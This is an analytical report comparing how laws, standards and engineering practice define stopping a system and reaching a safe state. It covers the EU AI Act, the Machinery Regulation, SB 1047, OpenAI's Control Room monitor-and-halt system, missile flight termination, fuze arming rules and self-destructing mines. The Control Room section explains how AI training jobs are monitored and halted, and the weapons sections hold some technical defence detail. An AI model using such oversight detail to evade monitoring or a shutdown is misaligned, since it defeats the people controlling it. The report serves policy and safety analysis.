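- The provider must build oversight measures into the system only where this is technically feasible, and may leave some or all of them to the deployer.
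- A "similar procedure" need not be a device. An instruction to phone the IT department might qualify.
- The stop has to be available only to the people assigned to oversee the system, whereas anyone nearby can press the red button on a machine.

The most exact requirement in Article 14 is that a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

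### A safe state for software that decides

The Act does not define "safe state". Halting a program that ranks job applicants is physically harmless, and the applicants can wait for a person to read their files. But if a program that sorts emergency calls by urgency is halted, dispatchers suddenly face an unsorted queue, which could be dangerous. The safe state then depends on having enough trained dispatchers on duty, which no software change can ensure. Waymo had the same problem during the San Francisco blackout, when its cars needed more human help than the company could supply.

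Software decisions also remain in effect after the software stops. Suppose a faulty credit-scoring program handles 20 applications a minute and runs for six hours before anyone notices the fault. Stopping it then changes none of the 7,200 decisions it has made, and the lender still has to find the affected customers and reconsider their applications. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but does not make reversal part of reaching a safe state. Military software that recommends targets would raise the same problem, because stopping it would not withdraw a recommendation that a gun crew had already received.

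Article 14 of the AI Act sets no time limit for the halt. A single limit would make little sense, because an hour might be soon enough for a hiring tool but far too late for software that controls traffic lights. Machine standards handle such differences with methods like the formula that uses a robot's stopping time to calculate how far away its sensor must be. The Act has no comparable method for calculating a stopping time from the speed at which harm accumulates.

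The EU AI Act also doesn't say how reliable the stop must be. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but gives no failure rate. The Act also doesn't require the stop to be independent of the software being stopped. If the stop button is on a web page that runs on the same server as the AI system, an overload could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and testers could easily overlook it in a demonstration under light load.

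### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For the products in Annex I, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the duty until it significantly changes the design. A system with no usable stop could therefore remain on sale well after 2027. If the system is meant for public authorities, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

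Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and lists human oversight among the subjects in development. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body.

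StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight, and as not specific to any sector. A standard that has to suit both hiring software and medical devices is unlikely to set a stopping time or a failure rate. It could still require each provider to choose, justify and test these figures, which would be a large improvement on Article 14 alone.

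The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) also announced an exceptional measure under which an AI standard can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. An engineer who objected in October 2026 that the draft's stop requirements were too vague might therefore see no change in the first edition.

Another standard, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal approval vote closed in June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. A good quality system makes it more likely that someone tests the stop, but it doesn't determine what the stop must do.

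For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, including whether the stop works. The main exception is biometric systems, which a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) must check unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards. AI in a product follows that product's assessment procedure. The 2026 regulation clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body's assessment.

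The regulation also lets notified bodies already working under the product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for products begin to apply, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue these assessments.

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Its emergency-stop rule, in section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III, closely follows the 2006 directive it replaces. The stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The rule matches ISO 13850 in its latching and reset requirements and in its exemption for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation also exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines.

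This rule also contains no numbers, but it is much easier to apply than Article 14 because the machine standards supply the detail. Other parts of the regulation add requirements for keeping a stopped machine safe. The consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, requires machines to have a means of isolating them from every energy source. Workers must be able to lock the isolating device if they cannot see, from everywhere they have access, that the energy is still off. It must also be possible to discharge any energy left in the circuits without endangering anyone.

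The addition most relevant to weapons is section 3.2.4, on autonomous mobile machinery such as a driverless tractor or mining truck. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" through which a person at a distance receives information and can intervene. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. This is somewhat wider than safe remote stopping, which is how HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, summarises it. For example, a supervisor could use the function to park a tractor at the edge of a field, but not to plough the field by remote control.

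The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, and warn of dangerous situations that require intervention. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. The American weapons directive does not make operation depend in this way on a person's ability to stop the machine. Applied to a drone, this rule would prevent attacks whenever supervision was lost, but it would also let an enemy disable the drone by jamming its communications link.

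Section 3.2.4 lets the supervisor use the supervisory function only when able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and when the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting or moving a machine, but it looks poorly drafted because, read literally, it also applies to stopping. A supervisor whose camera had failed might be unable to send a stop command. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a weapons rule based on section 3.2.4 should exempt stop commands from this condition.

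Under a separate rule in the regulation, machines that a person drives by remote control must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a time the manufacturer specifies. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machinery law therefore already covers some attacks, although most manufacturers would not reasonably foresee one by a hostile army.

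The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Machinery Regulation will reflect those requirements instead, according to a memorandum for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Commission must add them to the regulation's Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will have to fit the "stop" button or similar procedure in Article 14 of the AI Act into a law that already requires a latching emergency stop. If it does this well, the result could be the first detailed legal description of how to stop a machine controlled by AI.

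### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was written for large AI models running in data centres, unlike the two EU stop rules. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

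The bill defined a full shutdown as ceasing to train the model, to operate it where the developer controls it, and to operate any derivatives that the developer controls. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a similar ability to shut down a customer's resources. Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown.

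Much of the criticism concerned open models, which anyone can download and run. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might later shut down. By then, Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to disable copies that other people had downloaded. The change answered much of the objection, but it left the duty weakest for the copies that are hardest to stop, including stolen ones. A weapon that an enemy has captured, or that has lost its communications link, is similarly hard to stop.

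A shutdown can also harm people who rely on the model. If a hospital or an electricity grid uses it, stopping it at once may be worse than letting it run for another hour. The bill required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it did not require them to prepare a fallback or give customers time to switch to one. The bill also did not define "promptly".

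SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, a stricter check than under the AI Act, where most Annex III providers can assess their own compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not cite the shutdown duty as a reason for the veto.

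Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. No law passed in 2025 or 2026 appears to require developers of large models to be able to shut them down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require this and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it was still in committee in early September. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power covers the model's availability on the market and doesn't oblige the provider to build any particular means of stopping it.

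### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a specific stopping time, which the laws lack. It describes a central system that tracks the jobs using models across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the halt works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference (the computation that produces a model's output), the inference software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier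 permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

This resembles a category 0 stop with a delay, because it takes away what the model needs to act. Refusing an AI agent's next request would not necessarily end a program the agent had already started on another computer, just as cutting power to a motor does not always stop its spindle immediately. The delay matters more when many agents work at once. If 1,000 agents each issue a command every five seconds, they can issue 7,000 commands in 35 seconds.

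The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI described a process that gave staff 30 minutes to verify an automated alert. If that allowance still applies to some alerts, verification could take about 50 times as long as the halt.

Control Room is designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference software rejects all requests that Control Room governs until the service returns. The conveyor circuit in which a broken wire stops the belt works on the same principle. This design suits research because an unnecessary halt mostly wastes computing time. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own means of taking a model offline.

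The method works only if the model needs authorization from OpenAI's computers each time it produces output. A weapon that carries its own computer does not need this authorization, and one that relied on a distant computer for every decision would stop working whenever the link failed.

### How much engineering each text contains

| Text | Time to stop | End state | Holding and restarting | Reliability |
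|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine standards | Measured where it sets the distance to a sensor | Hazard ended, normally with power removed | Latch, manual reset, separate start | At least performance level c for the emergency stop |
| Machinery Regulation | As quickly as possible without added risk | Hazardous process ended | Latch; release only permits a restart | Must withstand faults and foreseeable attacks; no rate |
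| AI Act, Article 14 | None | "Safe state", undefined | None | General robustness duty in Article 15; no rate |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Promptly" | Training and operation ended | None | Yearly independent audit; no rate |
| OpenAI's Control Room | 35 seconds at most | No further model output | Refuses requests from a stopped job | Refuses requests if the system itself fails |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to the standards. By design, legislators set general goals and engineers write the measurable requirements in standards, which they can revise without changing the law. The AI Act works the same way, so the vagueness of Article 14 would matter less if a good oversight standard existed. Until one does, each provider has to decide for itself what counts as a safe state.

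Directive 3000.09, like Article 14, needs a standard to complete it, but no public body is known to be drafting one for the directive. If a defence ministry copied the AI Act's stop clause into its policy, the policy would refer to a "safe state" without defining it or specifying a deadline for reaching it or a failure rate.

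## Test missiles, fuzes and mines that already have to stop or become harmless

Military engineers have designed test missiles, fuzes and mines to meet time limits and maximum failure rates for decades. A test range can require a missile to carry equipment that ends its flight if it goes off course. Fuze designers must keep the chance of a warhead arming too early below a stated limit, and certain mines must destroy themselves or stop working within a set number of days.

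### Ending the flight of a test missile

A flight termination system is independent equipment that ends a stray missile's flight. The main American rules for these systems are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which the major military ranges drew up with NASA and other agencies. The standard applies whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system.

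The standard requires that termination be irrevocable and that the debris not endanger any protected area, even in the worst expected wind. A rocket must lose its thrust, for example because a charge breaks open the motor, but the propellant must not detonate. For an aircraft, it may be better to force the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding. The safe state is therefore a crash in a place the range has kept clear of people. In war, a commander can rarely clear the ground under a weapon's whole flight path, so the same crash might kill someone.

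The system must work even when other equipment on the missile has failed, so it has its own receivers and batteries. It normally has two channels, each with its own power source, cables and connectors. Designers mount the channels as far apart as possible, ideally on opposite sides of the missile, so that damage in one place cannot disable both. The channels may share a passive part such as an antenna. Across 95 per cent of the directions around the missile, the radio signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) more powerful than the receiver needs.

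A receiver must get a valid "arm" command before it accepts a "terminate" command. On one common type, each command is its own combination of tones. Range safety staff operate the console, and the missile's developers need their approval to activate the system. This takes the decision away from people who have reason to hope the missile will recover.

Remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot need only one independent termination channel, and their ordinary control link can serve as the second. The independent channel has priority, and the control link must not be able to override it.

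### When the signal or the track is lost

A test flight can continue after losing the radio signal, but a range can approve a fail-safe that terminates the flight if the receiver gets no valid signal for longer than a set time or if its supply voltage drops too low. The Range Commanders Council bases the time limit on how the vehicle performs. For example, a missile flying at 800 metres per second with a two-second limit would travel 1.6 kilometres after losing the signal before the fail-safe acted.

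Engineers can connect two receivers so that any receiver with a signal blocks the other's fail-safe. The flight then ends only if both lose the signal, so one faulty receiver cannot destroy a healthy missile. The missile's developers must still formally accept the risk of an unnecessary termination. The rule is stricter for remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot. Losing the control link must make the aircraft unstable, so that it comes down inside the evacuated area.

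The standard also covers autonomous flight termination, in which an onboard computer compares the missile's movements with preset limits and ends the flight without a command if the missile exceeds them. This is the equivalent of a protective stop. Autonomous termination can replace the commanded system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

An autonomous system needs at least two independent tracking sources, and no gap in the tracking data may last longer than three seconds. The test range can relax some requirements where losing the tracking equipment would threaten only the success of the test, which presumably means designs in which lost data ends the flight. A tracker that keeps reporting a believable but wrong position is more dangerous, so the standard forbids any single failure that could cause this without being detected.

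### Checking the system before launch

Each component of the termination system has to pass tests of heat, vibration, shock and other conditions, with a margin beyond what engineers expect in flight. Engineers also have to consider how the missile might break up, because a termination system that breaks off first is useless. An analysis of every component must show that a single bent connector pin can't set off the system or prevent it from working.

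Engineers must test components such as firing units and fuel valves within the 180 days before launch, and the radio equipment within 90. Within three days of the flight, they test the complete system in its final configuration, on its flight batteries. For this test, they replace the explosive initiators with simulators that measure whether enough energy arrives to fire the real ones. They normally run a final radio test within an hour of launch.

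Engineers must repeat the complete test if someone later disconnects a cable or lightning strikes. If any part of the termination system fails in flight, all approvals for later flights lapse until the range accepts a written explanation and corrective action. A rule like this would cover the kind of near miss that SAE worried would go unreported under the UN driving rules, because it applies even when the flight ends harmlessly.

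### How to claim 0.999 without 2,995 tests

A flight termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence. The reliability figure is the probability that the system works on a mission, whereas a robot's performance level limits dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose a system's true reliability is exactly 0.999. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the reliability is at least 0.999, engineers need a run of successes so long that a system at the limit would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

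0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They would therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, they would need about 4,740 in total, with no further failures. No missile programme could afford this many flights, particularly because a full test of the system destroys the missile.

Designers justify the reliability figure by estimating how often each part fails under its expected load, over at least 150 per cent of the planned flight time, and combining the results. They also look for any single fault that could disable the system.

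In theory, redundancy makes the target much easier to reach. If two independent channels each work 97 per cent of the time, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, so the system's reliability is 0.9991. Showing 97 per cent reliability for one channel takes only 99 successful trials. But if just 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause, those failures alone disable both channels in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 of cases, and the system misses the target.

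The Range Commanders Council also treats the reliability requirement as met if the system meets the standard's other requirements for design, component tests and pre-flight checks. The 0.999 figure is therefore partly a convention, and no range has to observe it directly. The standard cites a 1991 reliability handbook for the parts analysis. However, its margins draw on many earlier flights, including ones that went wrong.

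### Why fielded missiles leave it out

Under the standard, the termination system needs to work only while a range is responsible for the flight's safety. The standard doesn't require a weapon to carry the system into combat, and operational missiles generally don't have one. In a test missile, the equipment commonly takes up space that would otherwise hold the warhead.

It would also let an enemy who stole or forged the terminate command use it against a working missile. Encryption would make forgery much harder but wouldn't prevent jamming, which could bring the missile down if its fail-safe responded to a lost signal. A test range avoids most of this problem because it assigns the frequencies and checks beforehand that its transmitters, radars and other equipment don't interfere with the missile's receiver.

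False alarms are also more serious in combat. Destroying a healthy missile on a test range wastes a test and some money, but in combat it may leave an army's own troops undefended. Leaving the system out is reasonable for a missile that reaches its target in a minute or two, but harder to justify for a drone that may circle over a town for hours.

### Keeping a warhead from arming too early

Fielded weapons do keep their fuze safety features. A fuze sets off the warhead, but it must also keep the warhead from exploding in storage, on a lorry or beside the launch crew. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing from the American defence industry association NDIA, explains that most fuze safety rules followed fatal accidents. Fuzes up to and including those of the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism. The requirement for two independent launch conditions before arming began with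 the fuzes of the Second World War.

For an artillery shell, these conditions can be the acceleration in the barrel and the spin from the barrel's grooves. Dropping the shell off a lorry might briefly produce a similar acceleration, but it wouldn't make the shell spin.

The current American standard is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). According to a briefing from NDIA, the fuze's safety features must prevent arming until the fuze has sensed valid launch conditions and a delay has given the weapon time to get clear of the people who fired it. Some electronic fuzes have no physical barrier between the initiator and the main charge. These need at least three breaks in the path of the firing energy, controlled by at least two safety features. One break must work in a static mode and another in a dynamic mode, presumably so that a single output stuck on cannot close all the breaks.

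Fuze engineers distinguish a launch condition from a message about a launch. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* describes a design in which the weapon's guidance computer sends the fuze a report that it has measured an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. The quiz lists possible reasons this is invalid, including that a launch signal is only an event and that the fuze itself has not sensed the acceleration. If the fuze relied on the guidance computer, one software error could both misdirect the weapon and arm it.

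*MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, allows at most one safety failure in a million fuzes before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. For weapons fired from a tube, it allows at most one failure to prevent arming in 10,000 before the weapon leaves the tube. NATO's STANAG 4187 also limits the probability of arming between manufacture and the start of the arming sequence to one in a million, according to an NDIA briefing.

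Proving the one-in-a-million limit with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take almost three million fuzes without a failure. The American standard therefore requires designers to calculate the rate and verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". Designers also have to convince a review board. NDIA's list of these boards includes an Army fuze safety board and an Air Force board for non-nuclear weapons. By contrast, an industrial robot's complete protective stop may get no outside examination.

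Fuze rules mainly aim to keep fuzes safe, but they also set a deadline for a failed or expired fuze to become safe. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires an electrically fired fuze to get rid of its firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of its arming life, the period for which it is meant to stay armed. The means of doing this must resist common-cause failures, and the fuze must have features that help disposal teams make it safe. These provisions cover an end state, a time limit and what happens afterwards, which is more than the weapons directive does for an entire autonomous weapon.

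The main limitation is that the failure rates cover only the danger to the weapon's own side. Designers calculate them up to the point where the weapon is safely separated from its launcher, or where friendly forces no longer need protection. A fuze that meets every limit can therefore still arm as designed when the weapon is heading for the wrong target.

### An hour for a drifting mine

A sea mine that drifts away from the ship that laid it can't receive a stop command, so it must become harmless on its own. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the State Department, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.

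The one-hour limit means that a mine drifting in a two-knot current must become harmless within about 3.7 kilometres. But the convention sets no acceptable failure rate, so it can't be used to judge whether a design that leaves one mine in ten live is good enough.

According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has influenced customary law but has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. This is probably partly because it binds countries only if every party to the war has joined it. It also covers only automatic contact mines, which leaves out modern influence mines that respond to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. A rule for autonomous weapons could become outdated in the same way if it named a particular technology, such as radio control, instead of the condition the weapon has to reach.

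### Ten mines in 10,000

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), better known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, does include failure rates in its rules for land mines. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine automatically. A mine self-deactivates when an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out, leaving the mine inoperable.

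The technical annex of *Amended Protocol II* sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft, and for other anti-personnel mines outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-destruction and self-deactivation together must leave no more than one in 1,000 able to function as a mine after 120 days.

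Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. At most 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and at most ten may still work after 120. If 1,000 do remain, the batteries have to disable at least 990 of them. If only 100 remain, the batteries can fail to disable ten of them and the army still meets the combined limit.

A battery is a good backup for a weapon out of reach, because it runs down without a radio link, a working timer or a decision by anyone, and jamming can't prevent that. But the mine may remain dangerous for up to four months, and someone who finds it can't tell from its appearance whether the battery is dead. The protocol addresses one related danger by banning anti-handling devices that can still work after the mine has deactivated. These devices go off when someone tampers with the mine.

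The annex requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to meet these rates, but prescribes no test. Proving the 10 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence would require testing 29 mines without a failure. The one-in-1,000 limit would require 2,995, the same number as for a flight termination system, but mines are cheap enough for an army to test thousands.

The exceptions are broad. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and no maximum failure rate is set for them. When states joined, they could delay compliance for existing anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. An army can also use hand-laid anti-personnel mines that never self-destruct if it fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving.

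That last exception resembles the preference for guards in machine safety. But in war, the fence protects civilians only while someone maintains it. Under the protocol, an army no longer has to guard and clear the area if an enemy attack forces it out and makes compliance impossible. The new occupier then has to maintain the protection as far as it can.

### What happened to self-destructing mines in Kuwait

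The best-documented use of self-destructing mines came before these limits existed. American forces used 117,634 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The mines were set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries should have run out within 120 days.

The Defense Department claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999 per cent. It based these figures on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, which left no live mine behind. With 95 per cent confidence, that result supports a combined failure rate no higher than about one in 22,000 under the test conditions. Establishing the 99.999 per cent figure from tests alone, at the same confidence, would take about 300,000 mines without a failure.

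At the claimed self-destruction rate, the whole war should have left about 12 unexploded mines. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977. Most of the mines used in the war were anti-tank mines, but CMS counted 1,026 anti-personnel mines, or 3.7 per cent of all the anti-personnel mines used. If that count is right, the true failure rate was probably higher, because other mines may have failed elsewhere in Kuwait or in Iraq.

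The table applies this and other rates to 10,000 mines. The rows are not exactly comparable because some dud counts include mines that never armed.

| Basis for the rate | Duds or failures to self-destruct per 10,000 mines |
|---|---|
| Limit in Amended Protocol II, after 30 days | 1,000 |
| Defense Department's claim | 1 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 200 to 500 |
| Anti-personnel mines that CMS reported | At least 367 |
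| Army study of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, 2000 | Over 700 or over 1,000, depending on the fuze |

In one test of mines for the Volcano dispenser, which scatters them from a vehicle or helicopter, 66 of 564 failed. The danger to anyone walking through the area later was smaller than that failure rate suggests, because the failures included 24 mines that had never armed and six that exploded early. GAO mentions only one dud that could still explode.

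*Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, from the American watchdog group POGO, contrasted the contractor's findings in Kuwait with the 12 duds expected. Some American commanders were reluctant to lay mines where their own troops might have to pass, partly because of the unexpectedly high dud rates.

The Department of Defense replied that data from the contractor, CMS, were unreliable. CMS had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432. The department also accused GAO of confusing mines with other unexploded munitions and of implying, without evidence, that American mines had caused American casualties. The services had attributed no casualties to American mines, though 142 cases involved an unidentified mine or other unexploded ordnance.

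The objection about the 746 duds is serious, because either CMS misidentified some mines or the military's records were incomplete. But removing all 746 still leaves 1,231, about 100 times the expected number. GAO added that the Pentagon's mine programme manager had visited the clearance work and considered its records accurate, and that the department offered no alternative count. The claim of one failure in 10,000 is therefore hard to believe for that battlefield, though the true rate is unknown.

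Field conditions probably explain part of the difference. According to Army manuals, self-destruction becomes less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. American mines had used the same self-destruction and self-deactivation design since 1970, so a weakness to heat or sand could affect many types at once. Testers at a proving ground would find such a weakness only if they reproduced those conditions.

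Nobody appears to have established how many of the Kuwaiti duds could still function as mines after 120 days. The clearance teams treated them all as dangerous. Some team members believed that a few had exploded without an apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine that did this might comply with the protocol, because it would no longer respond to a person's approach, but it could still kill someone nearby.

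*US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reported in July that the Army was testing an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the field manual's failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, about 19 to 48 mines from a full load would fail to self-destruct on time.

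## Which civilian stop designs would work on a weapon

A mine that deactivates itself never has to work again, but a gun turret or an armed drone may have to stop and then resume within seconds. Its designer has to decide exactly what a stop takes away. An autonomous weapon has at least four functions that can stop separately:

- movement, of the whole vehicle or only of a turning barrel
- sensing, with cameras, radar and navigation equipment
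- target selection, in which software picks an object to attack
- release of force, such as firing a gun or detonating a warhead

Stopping a turret from turning keeps it from crushing anyone, but it can still shoot. Stopping target selection prevents new attacks but doesn't end one already under way. Switching off the sensors is rarely wise, because the operator needs them to see whether the danger has passed and a moving weapon needs them to avoid collisions. Releasing force does the most harm, so that function needs the most dependable stop.

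### Stop categories for firing

The three stop categories for machines differ in what happens to the power that moves the machine. No published standard appears to apply them to the power that fires a weapon, so the mapping in this table is an original, unofficial proposal. The loitering munition in the table is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

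| Category for release | Ground turret | Loitering munition | Ship's missile-defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cut firing power at once | Gun can't fire, though the barrel may still turn | Warhead can't detonate as designed, but the munition still has to come down somewhere | Ship loses the gun until someone restores the power |
| 1: break off, move to a safe place, then disarm | Barrel turns to a clear direction, then firing power goes off | Munition flies to empty ground and disarms | Gun turns away from friendly ships and aircraft, then loses firing power |
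| 2: hold fire with sensors on | Gun keeps tracking and can resume at once | Munition circles until its operator decides or its battery runs low | Gun keeps tracking incoming missiles and can resume at once |

Category 0 suits the turret. If the firing circuit is separate from the motors that turn the barrel, a designer can cut the firing power immediately and still let the barrel turn to a clear direction. Turning the barrel is worthwhile because a round left in a hot barrel can go off by itself.

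The ship's gun needs a category 2 stop the most, because stopping it can be fatal. If a missile approaches at 300 metres per second and the gun can hit it from two kilometres away, the gun has less than seven seconds to shoot it down. If an operator holds fire to spare a friendly helicopter, the missile comes 300 metres closer every second. A stop that a sailor had to reset at the gun would probably leave the ship undefended against that missile.

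Like any category 2 stop, holding fire depends on the controls working properly. It is adequate when the surroundings have changed, such as when a helicopter has flown into the line of fire. But if the weapon is malfunctioning, the fault may lie in the software that is supposed to hold fire, so the operator also needs a way to cut the firing power.

### Cutting all power to a munition in flight

Cutting the firing power on a loitering munition is very different from cutting all its power. Take a munition flying level at 28 metres per second, 300 metres above flat ground. If it loses all power and simply falls, ignoring drag, the fall lasts

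t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 300 / 9.81) ≈ 7.8 seconds

A weapon shut down while flying at 28 metres per second keeps its forward speed during a 7.8-second fall, so it lands about 220 metres further on, at roughly 80 metres per second. An operator who stops it to protect the people directly below may therefore drop it on people two streets away. Each second of delay on the link moves the impact another 28 metres.

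A real munition has wings, so without working controls it might tumble and land short, or glide well past 220 metres. If the motor stops but the control surfaces keep power, it can make a controlled glide. At an assumed glide ratio of eight (eight metres forward for every metre of height lost), it could reach ground up to 2.4 kilometres away in about a minute and a half. Category 1 therefore suits it best. The warhead must also stay unarmed until the final dive, or be able to return to a safe state after arming. Otherwise the munition may still explode where it lands.

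### How robot competitions adapted the emergency stop

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, adapted the emergency stop to driverless vehicles more than 20 years ago. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, in a version from April 2003, set the terms for a race between Los Angeles and Las Vegas that the agency organised to encourage work on autonomous combat vehicles. Every vehicle needed two kinds of stop:

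- In the normal mode, the onboard computer brought the vehicle to a halt and kept everything powered. The vehicle could drive on when DARPA withdrew the signal.
- The disable mode shut down the engine and as many other systems as necessary, for example by cutting the fuel pump. DARPA preferred this mode to latch, and kept it for vehicles that had failed to obey the normal stop or that it had disqualified.

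The normal mode resembles a category 2 stop, while the disable mode ends with the power off. With both modes, DARPA's staff could try the reversible stop first. A button on the outside of the vehicle also triggered the disable mode, and it had to be safe to press while the vehicle was moving at walking pace.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) apply to unarmed robots and drones that look for casualties after a disaster. They contain three tiers of stop.

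| Tier | Who uses it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1: wireless | The team | Ground robots stop within 30 seconds; drones hover or return to their launch point |
| 2: wireless | DARPA | Ground robots pause with their power on |
| 3: button on any robot over 10 kilograms | Recovery staff | Robot is motionless within 5 seconds |

The June 2026 version added guidance that tier 2 should stop a ground robot's movement without powering it down, since a legged robot that needs power to stand might otherwise fall over. Most of the drones are not allowed to land where they are unless the operator tells them to. Under these rules, then, the safe way to stop already depends on the type of machine. However, the times suit slow robots, since a munition flying at 28 metres per second would cover 840 metres in 30 seconds.

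ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025), draft rules for the 2026 European Land Robot Trials, requires a wireless stop that also applies the brakes, so that a vehicle stays put on a slope. Its wiring must survive damp, dust and vibration. The organisers warn teams not to expect continuous broadband radio contact, but a technical assistant accompanies each vehicle along the course. At DARPA's 2007 race, a supervisor in a chase car followed each robot and could pause or disable it by radio.

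An army can't send someone with a stop button to follow every weapon. The stop signal is also less likely to be interfered with in the competitions than in war, because DARPA disqualifies teams that misuse their radios, and an enemy faces no such penalty.

### The Pentagon's safety precepts

The US Department of Defense has also published guidance for its own uncrewed systems, including armed ones. Its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 precepts, general rules that a programme should follow unless it gives engineering reasons not to. The guide presents many of them as practical ways to make a system "reliable" and "governable", two of the department's ethical principles for AI.

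The guide covers several steps of a stop that Directive 3000.09 leaves out:

- An abort function should take the system to a safe state and alert whoever controls it.
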